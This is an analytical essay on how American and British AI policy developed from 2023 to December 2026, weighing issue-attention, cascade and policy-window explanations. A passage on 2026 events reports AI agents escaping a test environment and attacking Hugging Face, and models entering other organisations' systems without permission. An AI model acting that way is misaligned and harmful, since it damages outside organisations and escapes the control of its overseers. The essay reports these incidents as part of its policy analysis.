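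Competition with the EU probably did not start American and British government action on AI in 2023. The EU had been working on the AI Act since 2018 and published a draft in 2021, yet neither the US nor the UK government tried to overtake it with rules of its own in 2021 or 2022. Something else had to make AI urgent first, and then the EU's head start may have given both governments another reason to hurry.

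Rivalry over the technology is more useful for explaining why rules were weak. China's April draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is practically impossible with text from the internet. By July, officials asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy and had exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Chinese firms were trying to catch up with OpenAI. Their government relaxed the demands that would have slowed them most, but kept control over what chatbots could say about politics.

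## Did the 2023 changes last?

The British and American institutes for testing AI models survived changes of government, under new names. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, though agencies kept parts of it, and the summits that began at Bletchley turned to other subjects. If a cascade produced these measures, they should have weakened as alarm faded. If they were a punctuation, they should leave lasting institutions. If they came from a policy window, their results should depend on later politics.

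### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how alarm fades long before Kuran and Sunstein wrote. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's view of most American "crises" depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of growing interest followed by "increasing boredom". He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

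1. Experts worry about a bad condition, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
4. Many people become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue takes their attention.
5. The issue gets little attention, though more than before the alarm. Agencies and programmes from the second stage usually carry on.

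Musk's warnings in 2017 belong to the first stage and the events of 2023 to the second. By 2025, in what resembles the third stage, many American politicians were talking about the possible drawbacks of regulation, especially the risk of falling behind China.

Downs expected that, in the fifth stage, agencies would outlive the public's interest, so an institute's survival alone does little to distinguish his account from punctuated equilibrium. To support punctuated equilibrium, the institute should also keep doing roughly what its founders intended and have defenders outside it.

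### What remained of the executive order

Biden's officials needed further rules to make the order's demands on companies permanent, and they did not finish them. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, reports in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* that the Commerce Department proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 and one on powerful models that September. It had finalised neither when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Institutional friction inside the executive branch had therefore weakened the order's strongest provisions before Trump took office.

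The practices for the government's own use of AI lasted much better. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact AI". This new category combined Biden's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and let people intervene. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that agencies also had to keep their chief AI officers, whom the White House now wanted to act as "change agents and AI advocates".

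Trump's officials could keep these practices without crediting Biden. OMB cited two statutes and an order that Trump had signed in December 2020. The officials also kept NIST's risk framework, although Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that NIST was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

Building on older policies did not protect every 2023 measure. The cloud rule and the synthetic DNA rules both drew on policies from before Biden's presidency, but in 2025 Trump countermanded the DNA screening requirements for funded research, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). He gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House science office that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.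 On its official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR promises an update once it is available.

The practices that lasted applied to the government itself, and agencies had already appointed people to carry them out. This fits punctuated equilibrium fairly well, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a president who wanted less regulation of industry had little reason to object to rules for his own agencies.

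### Institutes and summits

The US AI Safety Institute outlived the order partly because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. It also had defenders. ARI helped lead a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, that wanted Congress to give the institute a basis in law. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its remit to put more weight on promoting the industry.

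A year later Trump wanted the government to assess the hacking abilities of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave the main decisions to the National Security Agency and had officials consult NIST, the renamed institute's parent. The institute survived, but the president gave the lead role in its original subject to a different venue.

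The British institute kept more of its original purpose. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Sunak had included in its work. It continued to test the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. It also supports the scientific report that Sunak proposed at Bletchley, for which more than thirty governments nominate advisers. (Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI, which belongs to the advocacy infrastructure behind the institute, but the early access is a matter of record.)

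Governments continued to hold AI summits after 2023, meeting in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one. In Seoul, sixteen companies still promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

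Nadesalingam points out in an opinion piece, *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, that none of the three later hosts kept "Safety" in the title. He describes the Delhi summit as closer to a trade fair, with about 150 academics among many hundreds of people from industry. As an academic, he has a stake in the complaint, but Delhi's seven-part agenda included economic growth and the wider social uses of AI, which supports his point that the subject had changed. Bletchley's organisers had created a regular meeting, and each later host could decide its purpose.

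### A new government or a fading alarm?

Two Senate hearings seem to show that the alarm about AI had gone by 2025. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of 16 May 2023, where senators and witnesses discussed licences and a new agency, with a Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race", whose Republican chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". Altman testified at both. He suggested licences in 2023, but in 2025 he said that making companies get approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous".

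The contrast is real, but it has several causes. A different committee held the 2025 hearing, and Republicans had taken control of the Senate that January. Cruz had opposed Biden's order while Biden was still president, so his opinions are poor evidence that anyone's concern had faded. Altman's are better evidence because he testified on the same subject both times. But the R Street Institute, which itself opposes licensing, thinks that he and other executives were partly responding to the new White House.

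Other evidence suggests that concern continued through 2025. That July, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An industry group counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025, up from the 38 that Stanford HAI counted in 2023. The two counts probably use different definitions, but a threefold increase would be unlikely if the issue were fading. Many of these laws concerned matters such as chatbots and hiring, though, so they are weak evidence of fear of extreme risks.

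A promise Trump made before the election explains the revocation itself more directly. The 2024 Republican platform called Biden's order "dangerous", according to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas".

Britain also changed its governing party, in July 2024, but Labour kept the AI Safety Institute that the Conservatives had founded. A change of government was therefore not enough to undo the results of 2023. It also mattered whether the incoming party had campaigned against them. Kingdon's account implies something close to this, though few outcomes could contradict the prediction that a policy's survival depends on later politics.

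American policy changed again in 2026 under the same president, which helps to separate the two causes. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before wider release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the shift to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to about 50 organisations in April, and to a similar model from OpenAI.

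New evidence of danger could therefore lead a government that had come to power promising less regulation to act, but only modestly. Trump cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order in May after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days with each model. The final text kept the arrangement voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement.

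### What set off the alarm of 2026

The wider alarm came after the June order. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when they got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic later reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

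These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the release of ChatGPT did, because they harmed particular organisations. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies responded in July with an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Public attention peaked later, in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly supported him. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post had over 110 million views and that influential figures in AI had said much the same for years.

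### Was it a cascade?

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026), the business editor of Fortune, uses Kuran and Sunstein's model to explain why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. He compares it with two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in 48 hours. Because the arguments were alike, Lichtenberg suggests that the warning's visibility may itself have drawn more attention to it. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

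His best evidence may be that two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account after he spoke. This looks like a reputational cascade, even if they already believed the account. Cruz, who had chaired the hearing on winning the AI race sixteen months earlier, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours.

View counts record how often a post appeared on a screen, which may have little to do with how many people believed it.

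The main objection to the cascade explanation is that Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face came between Sharma's resignation in February and Coxon's in September. People who had read about the attack did not need Coxon to tell them that AI agents could escape control, and Kuran and Sunstein would not count their separate reactions as a cascade.

But the incidents alone don't explain the timing very well. If they had been enough, alarm should have peaked in July or August. The employees' letter, which Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, should also have attracted more attention than one researcher's resignation. The incidents probably made the public more willing to believe a warning, and the post then spread for some of the reasons Lichtenberg gives.

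He also offers a rival cause, which is that voters who already resented AI companies over electricity prices had a reason to welcome bad news about them. Polls showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it was a bad idea to build them quickly. Baumgartner and Jones would call this a policy image that turned negative for reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

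Whatever drove the public, a cascade that began in September cannot explain two steps that officials took earlier. Trump signed his order five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and three months before Coxon resigned. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill on AI on 4 June (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

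### Old proposals in new measures

Most of what governments and companies offered in 2026 had an earlier form, often from 2023 itself.

| Measure in 2026 | Month | Earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release | June | Access that three companies promised Sunak, 2023 |
| Rules for models above 10^26 operations, in Obernolte and Trahan's bill | July | Threshold in Biden's order, 2023 |
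| Embedded evaluators | September | Outside tests of GPT-4, 2023 |
| Ban on superintelligence, in a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | September | Pause letter, 2023 |
| Voluntary promises to the White House | September | The companies' promises to Biden, 2023 |
| External auditors | September | Recommended to laboratories, 2020 |

Of the 2023 changes, the companies' promises to the White House have the closest later match. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each of the six companies agreed to put controls on its models, create an internal team to check those controls, appoint an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord to the commitments that Biden negotiated in 2023. Trump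 had revoked Biden's executive order, but he too obtained commitments from companies, as Biden had done before issuing the order.

The accord also includes a newer promise that the companies will ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine connects this wording to incidents that three of the companies had disclosed. Officials and executives thus added a clause about the latest problem to a familiar kind of agreement, much as Kingdon would expect.

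Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, are harder to classify. Amodei proposed them on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Outside testing was already well established, but placing the testers permanently inside the company was less familiar in AI. American bank regulators, however, have long kept examiners at the largest banks.

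The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order outlasted the order itself. Obernolte and Trahan use it in their bill, the FRONTIER Act. They probably took it from the order or from state laws that already used it, because by 2026 it was no longer the obvious round number to choose. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

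An idea's age did not guarantee its adoption. Trump ruled out licensing in June, although it was at least as old as most of these proposals and some of his own officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI" in the spring. As in 2023, the weakest version of each idea had the best chance of adoption. Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

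### The position in December 2026

On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have their board committees meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether they meet these deadlines will be an early sign of how much the accord matters.

US states went further than the federal government. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reports, including mandatory safety audits in Illinois and a system for approving AI auditors in California. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence after Coxon's resignation, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, the government's institute still could not block a model's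 release.

Three months is too short to say whether Downs's cycle has begun to turn again. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so the answers may reflect concern about electricity bills more than fear of losing control of AI. Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

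AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a law should contain. For example, members had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.
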